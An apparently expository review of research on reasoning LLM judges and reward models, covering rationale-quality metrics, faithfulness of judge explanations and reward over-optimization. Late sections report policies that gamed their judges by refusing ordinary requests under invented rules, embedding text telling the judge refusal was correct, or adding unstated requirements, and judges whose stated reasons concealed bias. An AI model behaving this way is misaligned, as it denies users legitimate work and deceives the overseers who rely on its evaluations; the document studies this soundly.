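In *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* (2025), Ni, Fan and colleagues asked models to predict what share of annotators would give a particular label. The items were posts that people had labeled for hate speech or emotion, and pairs of chatbot responses from HelpSteer2. The researchers compared models trained to reason at length, mostly on problems with checkable answers, to ordinary chat models, which they tested with and without a brief chain of reasoning.

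The table shows how many percentage points the predictions were from the real share on HelpSteer2 pairs on which the annotators disagreed. Each figure is an average over five model sizes.

| Kind of model | No examples in the prompt | Five examples in the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Chat model, no reasoning | 27.2 | 28.4 |
| Chat model, brief reasoning | 20.2 | 27.9 |
| Model trained to reason at length | 24.0 | 28.6 |

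Brief reasoning helped, at least when models were given no examples, but models trained to reason at length did worse than chat models that reasoned briefly. Across all the datasets, the long-reasoning models beat the chat models in only 18% of comparisons on items people disagreed on. Forcing them to think longer rarely made a significant difference.

None of these results is very good. Ni and colleagues chose items on which at least a third of the annotators disagreed with the majority, so a model that always answered "50%" would never be off by more than 17 points. Every average error in the table is larger than that. The models weren't told that the items were divisive, but their errors show that they often predicted a much clearer preference than people had.

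To find out why, Ni and colleagues read 40 cases in which the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 and the chat model DeepSeek-V3 made different predictions. In 85% of them, R1's response focused on the annotation guidelines and treated them as if everyone would apply them the same way, while V3's took into account how people's backgrounds might lead them to different answers. Training on problems with one correct answer may encourage R1's approach. It would be a poor way to judge condolence notes, because a mention of heaven will comfort some families and upset others.

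Asking a judge how much people disagree works better than running it many times. On divisive items in the same study, models that stated the share of annotators directly came closer to the actual share in 98% of comparisons than models that gave ten separate answers. A judge can choose the same note in all ten runs even if half of all readers would prefer the other one, so its consistency may have little to do with how much people agree.

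In training, a decisive judge can therefore discard information that a simpler one would keep. If 60% of people prefer one kind of note to another, a scalar reward model that fits their choices well will score it about 0.4 higher. If 95% prefer it, the gap will be about 2.9. A reasoning judge that picks the same winner on every run treats the two cases alike, so the policy learns to favor a slight majority's preference as strongly as a nearly universal one.

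*Beyond Single-Point Judgment* (2025) proposes training the judge to predict the distribution of people's ratings instead of a single correct verdict. This would preserve the difference between a 60% preference and a 95% one, but measuring the distribution directly requires several people to rate the same responses, and such labels are scarce.

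## Do the errors move into the judge's written reasons?

If a judge picks the kinder of two condolence notes only because it is longer, its label is still correct, so label accuracy misses the error. In February 2026, two research groups looked for such errors by comparing judges' rationales with reference reasons.

### Two ways to score a rationale

Lai and colleagues use a second language model, the meta-judge, to compare a judge's rationale with a reference rationale. The meta-judge picks out the decisive points in the reference and checks whether the judge's rationale mentions them. It returns m = 1 for a match and m = 0 otherwise. With v for the judge's verdict and l for the label,

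spurious correctness = (pairs with v = l and m = 0) / (pairs with v = l)

This measure looks only at correct verdicts, so a judge could score well on it and still get many pairs wrong. Lai and colleagues therefore also report a fidelity score, the share of all pairs on which both the verdict and the rationale match:

fidelity = label accuracy × (1 − spurious correctness)

Wang and colleagues, most of whom work at Alibaba, give partial credit. One model splits the annotators' comments on a comparison into separate points. Another scores how fully each of the judge's reasons covers each point, from 0 to 1, and finds the one-to-one matching with the highest total, S. For N comparisons, where comparison k has n_k human points,

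rationale consistency = (1/N) × Σ (S_k / n_k)

In one comparison of two stories about characters from the manga series *Naruto*, annotators faulted story A for giving two characters the same name, neglecting the team's exploration and barely describing the planet where it is set. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash chose story B, as the annotators did, but most of its reasons were vague, such as "better plot". It earned 0.25 for partly identifying the duplicated name and nothing for the other two criticisms, so it scored 0.25/3, or 8.3%. DeepSeek-R1 made all three criticisms and scored 100%.

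Reasons that match nothing don't lower this score, so a judge can add an invented fault without penalty.

### How many human reasons do judges find?

Wang and colleagues tested 19 recent models on 1,000 comparisons from HelpSteer3, covering code, science, general requests and several languages. Each model could give five reasons, but even the best recovered about 40% of the points that humans had made. OpenAI's o3 and o3-mini had similar label accuracy, but o3-mini's rationale consistency was almost 50% lower. Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash differed in the same way.

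o3 and o3-mini were also the two judges in the earlier advertising example. A user had asked for ads for a game called Tips, with the message that playing in advance relieves stress, and had added "count limit 100". Both judges preferred set B. o3 noticed that set A never names the product and exceeds 100 characters, and that set B leaves out the idea of playing in advance. o3-mini instead gave set B credit for its heading, "Under 100 Characters", without checking the length of the ads. A policy trained against that judge could earn reward by announcing that it had met a limit.

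Even here, the experts' list is open to dispute. "Count limit 100" could mean words, and the four ads in set A total only about 65 words. If it means characters, the first ad is over the limit with its hashtags (119) and under it without them (95). A judge that read the limit as words would lose credit even though its interpretation was reasonable.

The 40% figure probably understates how well the best models judge. The human points pool comments from three annotators, so a single annotator might also miss some. The grading model also follows instructions to match strictly and favor low scores. The ranking of the models is more trustworthy than their scores, because a different grading model gave almost identical results and the ranking stayed similar on 207 creative-writing comparisons with other annotators (a rank correlation of 0.85).

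A bigger concern for open-ended tasks is what counts as a human point. For HelpSteer3, the model that splits the annotators' comments into points keeps only specific faults and discards praise and subjective remarks. This works well for code, where the better program is often the one without the bug. But the best thing about a condolence note may be its warmth, and a comment that mentioned only warmth would add nothing to the list of points. Like label accuracy, the measure is most informative about the parts of a response that a careful reader can check.

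Wang and colleagues call a right verdict with wrong reasons "deceptive alignment". AI safety researchers normally use that term for a model that pretends to share its developers' goals, but nothing in these results suggests that o3-mini was pretending. It may have judged the ads superficially.

### What rewarding only the verdict does to the reasons

To show that training moves errors from verdicts to reasons, we need to compare the same judge before and after training, because a gap between its verdicts and reasons isn't enough evidence by itself. Lai and colleagues trained two sizes of Qwen3 with a reward of 1 for a correct verdict and 0 for a wrong one. The table gives percentages before and after training.

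| Judge and benchmark | Label accuracy | Spurious correctness | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14B, HelpSteer3 | 74.1 → 75.5 | 40.0 → 46.9 | 44.5 → 40.1 |
| 14B, RewardBench 2 | 87.9 → 88.1 | 20.1 → 29.0 | 70.2 → 62.5 |
| 14B, PPE human preferences | 65.2 → 65.7 | 36.9 → 45.7 | 41.1 → 35.6 |
| 8B, HelpSteer3 | 72.9 → 72.9 | 45.8 → 44.6 | 39.5 → 40.4 |
| 8B, RewardBench 2 | 82.7 → 89.2 | 24.6 → 25.9 | 62.4 → 66.1 |
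| 8B, PPE human preferences | 62.2 → 63.7 | 45.2 → 47.4 | 34.1 → 33.5 |

The 14-billion-parameter judge on HelpSteer3 is the clearest case of relocated errors. Training added 14 correct verdicts per 1,000 pairs, but about 44 fewer verdicts were correct for the reference reason. Anyone looking only at accuracy would have concluded that the judge had improved.

The 8-billion-parameter judge does not show the same pattern. Its spurious correctness fell slightly on HelpSteer3 and rose only slightly on the other two benchmarks. On RewardBench 2, its verdicts that were correct for the reference reason rose by 37 per 1,000. So training on verdicts alone can make reasons worse, but doesn't always. With one training run per judge, it is hard to say how much of the difference is due to size.

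Wang and colleagues also found that a judge's rationale consistency fell after verdict-only training, from 25.1% to 21.1% on HelpSteer3 and from 23.9% to 16.8% on creative writing. The larger drop on creative writing fits the earlier point that several kinds of reasons can predict a chat label about equally well.

DeepSeek-R1 also labeled the flaws in each reason. The share of reasons that praised one response without comparing it with the other rose from 18% to 62%. The judge also cited less specific evidence and made more general remarks, such as calling one response "more detailed". These changes were not visible in the verdict reward during training, because it followed almost the same curve as in a run that also rewarded good reasons.

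### Similar accuracy, different policies

Bad reasons matter most for training if they lead to bad rewards. Lai and colleagues compared Qwen3-14B with RRM-32B, a specialized reasoning judge. Their label accuracy differed by at most 0.6 points on each of three benchmarks, but their spurious correctness differed much more: 40.0% against 59.0% on HelpSteer3, 20.1% against 36.7% on RewardBench 2, and 36.9% against 62.4% on PPE.

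They then used each judge to train a copy of Qwen3-8B, the policy. For every prompt, the judge compared the policy's response with one that another model had written in advance. The policy earned +1 if the judge preferred its response and −1 otherwise, with a rule against excessive length. Both policies' rewards rose steadily. On outside tests of general helpfulness, science and mathematics, code, and instruction-following, the policy trained against Qwen3-14B kept improving, while the one trained against RRM-32B got much worse.

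A sceptic would predict this result, but it comes from only one pair of runs, and the judges also differ in size and training. The policy receives only the +1 or −1, never the rationale, so bad reasons can harm it only if they accompany bad verdicts on the new responses it learns to write. The earlier example of a judge that looks only for bullet points shows that this is plausible. But RRM-32B could also have misjudged those responses for some reason largely unrelated to its rationales.

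### Thinking longer, and rewarding the reasons

Defenders of reasoning judges have two good replies. First, thinking usually improves the judge's reasons, even where it barely changes label accuracy. The table shows spurious correctness in percent, without and with thinking, for the four pairs whose accuracy appeared earlier.

| Pair | HelpSteer3 | RewardBench 2 | PPE, human preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
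| DeepSeek-V3.2, mode switch | 24.9 → 29.5 | 13.9 → 18.9 | 24.0 → 26.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, mode switch | 15.7 → 12.5 | 9.4 → 5.1 | 14.5 → 8.7 |
| GPT-5, separate models | 20.5 → 11.7 | 10.3 → 3.4 | 19.6 → 6.9 |
| Qwen3-4B, separate models | 44.8 → 34.9 | 27.4 → 19.3 | 44.8 → 33.7 |

Spurious correctness fell on every benchmark for three of the four pairs. In the GPT-5 pair, the thinking model matched slightly fewer labels but was right for the reference reason more often, which is the reverse of relocation. However, spurious correctness rose on all three benchmarks for one of the two mode switches, which are the cleaner comparisons.

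The other reply is that developers can reward the reasons directly. In Lai and colleagues' method, R-Align, the judge's reward is

R = 1 if v = l and m = 1, and 0 otherwise.

A correct verdict with the wrong reason now earns as little as a wrong verdict. Wang and colleagues use a graded version. The judge lists its reasons in order of importance, and the reward is

R = AP × 1[v = l]

where the second factor is 1 for a correct verdict and 0 for a wrong one. AP, or average precision, measures how many of the human points the judge found and how near the top of its list they are. For each reason that matches a human point, take the share of reasons up to that place in the list that match. Add up these shares and divide by the number of human points. If there are four human points and the judge's first and third reasons match, AP is (1/1 + 2/3)/4, or 0.42. If its third and fourth reasons match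 instead, AP is (1/3 + 2/4)/4, or 0.21.

The judge's reward has to depend on its verdict as well as its reasons. When Wang and colleagues rewarded only the reasons, the judge learned to give verdicts that contradicted those reasons.

Both methods improved judges compared with verdict-only training on the same data. On HelpSteer3, the 14-billion-parameter judge's spurious correctness was 29.2% with R-Align and 46.9% with verdict-only training, and its label accuracy was 76.3% and 75.5%, respectively. Wang and colleagues' method raised average accuracy on two benchmarks from 76.8% to 82.9% for a 14-billion-parameter judge and from 80.3% to 84.6% for a 30-billion-parameter one. It also raised rationale consistency to 37.2% on HelpSteer3. On creative writing, though, rationale consistency reached only 25.3%, 1.4 points higher than before any training.

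On RM-Bench, the larger of Wang and colleagues' judges gained 6.2 points in chat and lost 0.4 in mathematics compared with verdict-only training. The smaller one gained about 3 points in each. The larger judge was already right on 96% of the mathematics pairs, so it had little room to improve there. Rewarding reasons helped with chat, which is encouraging because most of the gains from reasoning there had been small.

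The resulting policies also improved. The table shows Lai and colleagues' results for the Qwen3-8B policy, including two of the eight benchmarks in the average.

| Judge that trained the policy | Average of eight benchmarks | WildBench | Arena-Hard v2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.9 | 72.8 | 26.5 |
| Qwen3-8B, no judge training | 58.1 | 79.4 | 46.6 |
| 8B, verdict-only reward | 57.6 | 84.3 | 53.1 |
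| 8B, R-Align | 59.7 | 89.2 | 59.5 |
| Qwen3-14B, no judge training | 59.1 | 83.7 | 51.0 |
| 14B, verdict-only reward | 59.4 | 88.1 | 55.9 |
| 14B, R-Align | 61.7 | 92.6 | 60.2 |

Wang and colleagues trained a different policy and tested it on Arena-Hard v2. The policy trained with the combined-reward judge scored 69.1% on creative writing, against 62.0% for the one trained with the verdict-only judge. On hard general prompts the difference was smaller (21.2% against 19.1%) and within the margin of error. Wang and colleagues suggest that creative-writing prompts contain many implicit constraints, such as required elements and word limits, which a judge with better reasons is more likely to check. If so, the policy may have become better at following instructions without writing much more moving stories. Language models also grade WildBench and Arena-Hard v2, so some of the gain could come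 from preferences that the graders share with the judges.

One result in Lai and colleagues' table weakens their explanation. Verdict-only training made the 14-billion-parameter judge's reasons much worse, yet the policy trained with it scored slightly higher on average than the one trained with the original Qwen3-14B (59.4 against 59.1). Whatever errors had moved into the judge's reasons did not visibly lower the policy's average score.

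They also report that, depending on the benchmark, the policies' average performance correlates at 0.92 to 0.96 with the judges' fidelity but only at 0.22 to 0.38 with their label accuracy. Much of this contrast comes from RRM-32B. Without it, the published figures for the other six policies give correlations of 0.81 to 0.92 for fidelity and 0.65 to 0.81 for label accuracy. Fidelity still seems to be the better predictor, but six policies are too few to conclude that with much confidence.

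### Who decides which reason is right?

All of Lai and colleagues' measurements depend on Gemini 3 Pro, which wrote the reference rationales and also served as the meta-judge. For HelpSteer3, it wrote the rationales by combining comments from three human annotators. RewardBench 2 and PPE have no such comments, so Gemini received the label and explained why the preferred response was better.

The instructions for those explanations tell Gemini to explain how tone, brevity or formatting justifies the label if the responses don't differ materially. A reference rationale can therefore praise bullet points, which is the kind of reason that spurious correctness is supposed to catch. PPE is the most doubtful case, because many of its labels may reflect one person's taste. A judge that doesn't match Gemini's explanation of such a label may still have reasoned well.

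Gemini 3 Pro's spurious correctness on PPE was 1.6%, by far the lowest, even though its label accuracy there was low. This result illustrates the problem, because Gemini was comparing its own reasons with reasons it had written itself.

Lai and colleagues compared the meta-judge's decisions with those of human annotators on 53 HelpSteer3 cases and found good agreement (an F1 score of 0.90, where 1 is perfect). But the annotators checked whether the two rationales matched, not whether the reference was right. The HelpSteer3 figures are the most credible because people supplied the reasons. The clearest case of relocation rests on those figures, so this criticism weakens it less than it weakens the PPE results.

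The same problem affects R-Align's results. Gemini also wrote the reference reasons that the judge was trained on, so a fall in spurious correctness partly means that the judge learned to explain preferences the way Gemini does. The gains in label accuracy and policy performance are better evidence, though they might also come from learning from a stronger model.

Two readers may prefer the same condolence note for different good reasons, one because it shares a memory of the garden and the other because it doesn't try to cheer the family up. Lai and colleagues acknowledge that a preference may have several valid reasons, but argue that this matters little in practice because strong models' reasons rarely differ from the reference. However, strong models also share many of their mistakes, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

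An October 2026 paper tries to do without reference reasons. Sun, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Judging the Justification*, score each rationale on three questions. Are its claims true and its inferences valid (soundness)? Does it address the important differences between the responses (coverage)? Do the points it establishes justify the verdict (decision support)? The overall score is

quality = (soundness × coverage × support)^(1/3)

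so a rationale that fails badly on one question can't make up for it on the others.

The method would catch the bullet-point rationale in the failed presentation example by giving it a low support score. For general requests, correctness and instruction-following each have a weight of 30%, completeness 25% and clarity 15%. The rationale establishes only that response A is clearer, so the method assumes the worst case for A, in which B is better on the other three criteria. On a scale from −1 (B is better on everything) to 1 (A is better on everything), A's guaranteed lead is 0.15 − 0.85 = −0.70. Rescaling this to run from 0 to 1 gives a support score of 0.15.

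Sun and colleagues then train the judge to prefer better rationales, even when all the sampled verdicts are correct. In one test, the share of rationales whose conclusion didn't follow fell from 21.5% to 3.3%. On RM-Bench, the Qwen3-8B judge scored 4.7 points higher in chat and 1.1 higher in mathematics than it did with verdict-only training. Its rationales also moved closer to the points human annotators made, even though those points weren't used in training.

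This is an improvement, since a reason that differs from the reference is no longer automatically wrong. But a language model still decides which differences are important, and the weights don't cover tact or warmth. In the presentation example, the reference explanation is that A acknowledges how the user feels, which would have to count as instruction-following or completeness.

### Did the reasons produce the verdict?

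A judge's reasons can be true, relevant and similar to a person's without having influenced its verdict. If the verdict is already fixed when the judge writes its reasons, improving those reasons may not change the reward the policy receives.

As late as August 2025, *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* noted that the studies it reviewed on judges' self-explanations had not examined whether the explanations were faithful, that is, whether they reflected what actually led to the verdict.

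One way to test faithfulness is to add irrelevant information and see whether it changes the verdict without appearing in the reasons. In *The Judge Who Never Admits*, Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026) attached false labels to pairs of stories from LitBench and pairs of factual answers, then swapped the labels. When one story was labelled as from 2025 and the other as from 1950, swapping the labels changed how often Claude 3 Haiku chose the first story by 71 percentage points. For GPT-4o, the change was 16 points. Neither model mentioned the dates in its reasons. Across all six models and all kinds of label, the average shift for stories was about 23 points, and the models mentioned the label in 2% of cases. For factual answers, the average shift was about 18 points, and they mentioned the label in 10% of cases.

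So the influence was stronger and less visible on the open-ended task. But the experiment used older models that did not reason at length, and they had to state their choice before their reason, so the reason couldn't have influenced the choice. The experiment shows that reasons produced this way are a poor guide to a judge's biases, but it doesn't show that a reasoning judge's written reasons would be an equally poor guide.

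Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026), in *Faithful or Fabricated?*, tested the effect of making judges write down evidence before scoring. Five small judges compared two summaries that one model had written as paraphrases of each other, so neither was better. Labels attributed one to a language model and the other to an older kind of summarizer. After each verdict, the researchers told the judge that the labels were the wrong way round. With an ordinary prompt, the judges changed 76% to 85% of their verdicts. When they had to write notes with quotations first and score from those notes alone, they changed 5% to 22%.

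Some of that stability comes from ties, because judges that wrote notes first called 82% to 94% of the unlabeled pairs equal. That is the right answer here, but it leaves fewer preferences to reverse. The researchers give no confidence intervals, and the judges had only 7 to 9 billion parameters. Even so, the result suggests that evidence written before a verdict can constrain that verdict.

Naming the criteria alone did not have this effect. Tapwal and colleagues also tested a prompt that asked judges to consider accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency but let them give the verdict before the explanation. When one summary was padded, these judges shifted towards it by 9 to 14 percentage points, compared with 4 to 11 for the ordinary prompt and at most 2 for the notes-first prompt. Judges given a rubric may just justify a preference for length by citing a criterion such as "completeness".

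*Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) adds evidence that writing out reasons can affect a judge's verdicts. Its judges normally explained themselves before choosing, and their judgments generally became less consistent when the researchers told them to give only the verdict. However, a judge could benefit from writing an explanation even if the explanation describes its decision inaccurately.

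Experiments on other tasks suggest that models often settle on an answer early. In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026), researchers could read a model's final answer from its internal activity before it began to reason. When they altered that activity to push the model towards a wrong answer, it sometimes invented facts to support that answer, or reached a conclusion that did not follow from its reasoning.

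In *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026) measured how much each step of a mathematical solution matters. They cut the reasoning off after a step, let the model finish 50 times, and counted how often it reached its original answer. In one geometry problem, a remark about rechecking the setup made no difference. A similar remark later on led the model to find a sign error and raised the share of runs that reached the original answer from about 52% to 94%. Other language models that read the reasoning were not good at identifying which steps mattered.

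These findings may not carry over to judges, but the second method should. Researchers could cut off a judge's reasoning about two condolence notes at several points and see when its verdict became nearly certain. If it was nearly certain before the first sentence, the rationale would do little more than justify a decision already made. Sun and colleagues come closest to such a test. They edited responses to change an important detail, and after training, one judge updated its comments in 88.9% of cases, up from 64.5%. They acknowledge that this shows the rationale changes with the evidence, but not that it reflects how the judge decides.

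### Can a bad rationale persuade its reader?

Developers might hope to catch bad reasons by reading them or by having another model read them. R-Align and the method of Wang and colleagues also use a second model during training, to reward good reasons. The judge then learns to write whatever that model accepts, which could include reasons that sound convincing but are wrong.

In *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality*, Tu, Ni and Bi (2026) asked Qwen3-8B 500 factual questions, of which it answered only 23% correctly. Other models then judged the answers, with or without seeing the reasoning behind them. A second copy of Qwen3-8B accepted about half of the wrong answers when it didn't see the reasoning and 86% when it did. In one case, the reasoning placed a song on the wrong album and then told a coherent story about a woman in the song's video.

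Claude Sonnet 4.5 became more careful, accepting 8% of wrong answers, down from 29%, but it also rejected 44% of correct answers, up from 9%. Better-written reasoning swayed even strong judges. When DeepSeek-V3.1 wrote both the answers and the reasoning, every judge accepted more answers after reading the reasoning.

The judges also responded to how smoothly the reasoning read. In another test, Tu and colleagues added four true but irrelevant facts at the start of the reasoning, such as how long the Earth takes to orbit the Sun. The share of answers that GPT-4o accepted fell from 49% to 18%, although the answers were the same. The judges in these experiments had to answer without reasoning first, so a reasoning judge might do better. But condolence notes would be harder for it to judge, because it couldn't expose a bad argument by finding a factual error.

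*A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026) found a similar effect in judges that grade answers about images. With the image, question and answer unchanged, an ordinary plausible explanation shifted the judges' verdicts about as much on average as deliberate persuasion did. A judge's rationale could therefore mislead a grading model even if training had done nothing to encourage misleading rationales.

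All of these experiments used models as readers. People might be easier or harder to persuade, and people would have to notice when a judge's reasons were wrong. A direct test would ask people to choose between two responses after reading no rationale, a rationale for the better response, or a rationale for the worse one. If those who read a rationale for the worse response chose the better response less often than those who read none, a judge's written reasons would be making its errors harder to catch.

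## What happens when a model is trained against a reasoning judge?

A test on fixed pairs of responses can't show which of a judge's errors a policy will learn to exploit. To find out, researchers have to train a policy against the judge and check the results independently.

### Over-optimization before reasoning judges

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how far a policy can raise its reward before quality starts to fall. They used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the gold standard to label pairs of responses, and trained much smaller scalar reward models on those labels. They then optimized a policy against each small model and scored the results with the gold-standard model.

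The small model's score kept rising, while the gold-standard score rose, peaked and then fell. Gao and colleagues found simple formulas for this curve. They measure how far the policy's outputs have moved from those of the starting policy with a quantity called KL divergence, and write d for its square root. If the "training" consists of sampling n responses and keeping the one with the highest reward, the gain in gold-standard score is

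R(d) = d(α − βd)

and for reinforcement learning it is

R(d) = d(α − β log d)

Here α reflects how much real quality the policy gains at first, and β how quickly the reward model's errors reduce that gain. In the first formula, for example, if α = 1 and β = 0.25, the gain peaks at 1 when d = 2, which corresponds to keeping the best of about 150 responses, and falls to zero at d = 4. Larger reward models and more training data improved gold-standard scores. A penalty for straying from the starting policy did not improve them, and worked much like stopping the training early.

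For quality to fall, the reward model has to overrate some feature that lets worse responses score well, and the policy has to find that feature. If the score were instead true quality plus random noise, both normally distributed and equally variable, half of every increase in the score would be real, and more optimization would be wasteful but never harmful. More recently, *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) repeated this kind of experiment with a 70-billion-parameter gold-standard model, and its formula fits the results very closely.

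### The same experiment with judges that reason

In March 2026, Liu and colleagues at Meta and Yale used this design to compare judges that reason with judges that don't. Their gold-standard judge was gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight reasoning model from OpenAI. It scored about 164,000 responses to a wide range of requests, on a scale from 0 to 9. Qwen3 models of 1.7 to 14 billion parameters then learned to predict those scores.

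The non-reasoning judges learned to output only the score. The reasoning judges, which went up to 8 billion parameters, first learned by distillation to reproduce both the reasoning and the score of gpt-oss-120b. They then went through reinforcement learning with the reward

R = 1 − (ŝ − s)²/81

where s is the gold-standard score and ŝ the judge's own. A judge that is one point off still earns 0.99, and one that is five points off earns 0.69. This second stage mostly taught the judges to finish their judgments in the right format, so nearly everything they knew about quality came from distillation.

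Each judge then provided the reward for training three policies: Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-4B. Training ran for up to 1,200 steps on about 117,000 new prompts, during which gpt-oss-120b scored the policies' responses to 1,000 other prompts.

The non-reasoning judges failed as Gao and colleagues would have predicted. Most policies trained against them eventually earned a perfect 9 from the training judge, but by the end every policy was getting low scores from gpt-oss-120b. Larger judges delayed the decline and allowed a higher peak, but even the 14-billion-parameter judge did not prevent it, and neither did penalties of several strengths for straying from the starting policy.

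Policies trained against the 4- and 8-billion-parameter reasoning judges also earned almost perfect scores from those judges, but their gold-standard scores kept rising too. The 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge outperformed a non-reasoning judge more than three times its size. Policies trained against the smallest reasoning judge, at 1.7 billion parameters, reached a higher peak gold-standard score than those trained against the non-reasoning judge of the same size. Their scores still declined afterward, but by less.

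The gold-standard scores rose slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then sharply, as if the policies had learned a new way to score well.

### What the best-scoring policy had learned

Liu and colleagues checked by hand more than 100 responses from the Llama policy trained against the 4-billion-parameter judge. The policy consistently refused ordinary requests, cited a made-up rule against them, and included text telling the judge that refusing was correct.

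In one case, a user asked for an essay of at least 350 words about habits to change in order to be successful. The policy refused, citing a rule it had invented, and the judge, gpt-oss-120b, gave the refusal a 9. In its written reasoning, the judge treated the rule as real and concluded that the policy had followed it. It also considered whether the response was trying to manipulate it, and decided that it wasn't.

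Earlier trials had produced manipulative responses, so Liu and colleagues had already told the judge, gpt-oss-120b, to look for them and score them very low. They then rewrote the instructions several times to target this particular strategy, but the judge still missed it.

The strategy also worked on a judge that was not used in training. On the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard v2, where GPT-4.1 compares each response with one from Gemini 2.0 Flash, the 8-billion-parameter Llama policy got one of the highest scores, 89.6%, even though it declined to write. OpenAI's o3 scored 92.4% and Gemini 2.5 scored 85.2%.

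It did much worse on the benchmark's hard prompts, which include mathematics and software engineering, scoring 39.1%. On these prompts, GPT-4.1 must write its own answer before comparing the two responses, which may make an empty response easier to recognize. But this step does not reliably keep GPT-4.1 from being fooled. In a smaller experiment, Liu and colleagues trained a Llama policy against an 8-billion-parameter judge that compared responses in pairs. The policy's responses added requirements the user had never stated, which the responses themselves met, and GPT-4.1 tended to treat those requirements as the user's own. That policy scored 90.8% on creative writing and 86.2% on hard prompts, almost level with o3.

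The two Qwen policies scored lower on Arena-Hard than the Llama policy. Liu and colleagues suspect that the starting model matters, and with so few runs it is hard to say how often training would produce a policy this effective. Still, the result should make us more cautious about other policies whose quality is judged by Arena-Hard scores, including those trained with judges rewarded for good reasons. Nothing suggests that those policies learned to refuse, but someone would have to read their responses to rule out manipulation, because a high score alone can't.

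### What made the difference

Several variations on the main experiment help explain why the policies trained against reasoning judges scored so well. The table shows how closely each judge agreed with gpt-oss-120b and what happened to the policies trained against it. Agreement is measured by Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance, with 100 as perfect agreement.

| Judge | How it was trained | Agreement | Policies' gold-standard scores |
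|---|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | scores only | 87.82 | rose, then collapsed |
| 14B, no reasoning, with rubrics | scores only | 89.72 | similar collapse |
| 4B, reasoning | distillation, then reinforcement learning | 85.94 | kept rising |
| 8B, reasoning | distillation, then reinforcement learning | 89.34 | kept rising |
| 4B, reasoning | reinforcement learning only | 85.10 | never became high |
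| 8B, reasoning | reinforcement learning only | 85.99 | never became high |
| 8B, about 200 tokens of reasoning | distillation from medium-effort reasoning | 85.99 | better than with 43 tokens, below the full version |
| 8B, about 43 tokens of reasoning | distillation from low-effort reasoning | 79.88 | more severe reward hacking |

A judge's agreement on fixed responses was a poor predictor of whether policies would exploit it in training. The 14-billion-parameter judge with rubrics had the highest agreement, and policies still exploited it. gpt-oss-120b wrote the rubrics, which listed what to look for in a response to each prompt. They were useful, raising an untrained judge's agreement from 41.73 to 60.90. But they were written without seeing the responses, so they were very unlikely to cover everything the policy would produce.

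The two 4-billion-parameter judges are an even closer comparison, because both reasoned and their agreement differed by less than a point. Policies trained against the judge that had learned from gpt-oss-120b's reasoning got high gold-standard scores, but those trained against the judge that had developed its own way of reasoning did not. Reasoning alone was therefore not enough, and an untrained Qwen3-4B that reasoned before scoring also led to very little improvement.

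Longer reasoning did help. The judge distilled from high-effort reasoning wrote about 982 tokens per judgment. It had higher agreement than the judges that wrote less, and the policies trained against it scored higher. Differences in training data could explain part of the gap, because the low-effort judge learned from about 125,000 examples and the others from about 165,000. But the medium-effort judge had as many examples as the high-effort one and still did worse.

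### Better judgment or a closer copy?

These results give some support to the view that reasoning improves judgment. More reasoning led to higher gold-standard scores, and the reasoning judges were much harder to exploit in ways that a stronger model would notice. The policies took many hundreds of steps to find a strategy that fooled the judges. Before that, the slow rise in gold-standard scores may have reflected real improvement, and stopping training at step 500 might have produced a better model.

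Alternatively, distillation may have made the small judges copy gpt-oss-120b more closely, including its weaknesses. A judge that has learned only to predict scores makes errors that gpt-oss-120b doesn't, so a policy that exploits them gets low scores from gpt-oss-120b. But if a small judge has learned to reason like gpt-oss-120b, the outputs it overrates will probably be overrated by gpt-oss-120b too. The policy's gold-standard score would then rise because both judges make the same mistakes.

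I find the second reading more convincing for the late surge in scores, because a refusal to write an essay is clearly worse than almost any essay. The need for distillation also supports this reading.

 Neither reading has had a direct test, because Liu and colleagues did not ask people to compare any of the policies' responses.

It would help to show people responses from several points in training, such as steps 300, 600 and 1,100. If they preferred the later responses until refusals took over, training against the reasoning judge was useful for most of the run. It would also help to distill a second judge from an equally strong but unrelated model, keeping only the reasoning that leads to the same scores gpt-oss-120b gave. If the benefit comes from better judgment, it should carry over to policies trained against the second judge. If it comes from closeness to gpt-oss-120b, those policies'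 gold-standard scores should collapse.

### When the gold standard does not reason

Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (October 2026) came close to reversing this design in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*. They trained judges of creative writing with a gold-standard judge that writes no reasons. The gold-standard judge is a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, trained on the Reddit votes in LitBench to pick the better of two stories. It agrees with the votes on 79% of held-out pairs.

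Smaller Qwen3 judges then learned from its verdicts, some by imitation to output only "A" or "B", and others by reinforcement learning to reason before answering. On fixed pairs of stories, the reasoning judges were more accurate at every size.

That result may also help explain why a judge on LitBench got worse when it learned to give reasons. Before training, a 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge matched the gold-standard verdicts 60.0% of the time. Imitating the reasoning of a larger model raised this only to 64.7%, while reinforcement learning raised it to 83.2%. So a judge can learn to reason usefully about stories, and imitation seems to have caused much of the LitBench judge's decline.

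The order reversed when the judges were used to train policies. In each round, a policy wrote two stories for a prompt, the judge chose one, and training made the chosen story more likely. The gold-standard judge compared stories from different stages of different training runs, and the researchers converted its choices into Elo ratings, which are also used to rank chess players. In seven of eight matched settings, the judge that gave only a verdict produced the policy with the higher peak rating.

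The average lead was 126 points, which on the usual Elo scale means winning about 67% of comparisons. In five of the eight settings, the lead was clearly larger than the uncertainty from the sample of comparisons, though this uncertainty doesn't include variation between training runs. Policies trained against reasoning judges lost more of their peak rating by the end of training, an average of 130 points compared with 60.

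More accurate judges did not always produce better policies, even when the judges came from the same training run. A reasoning judge saved after 250 steps of its own training produced a better policy than one saved after 300 steps, although the earlier judge was less accurate (79.2% versus 82.3%).

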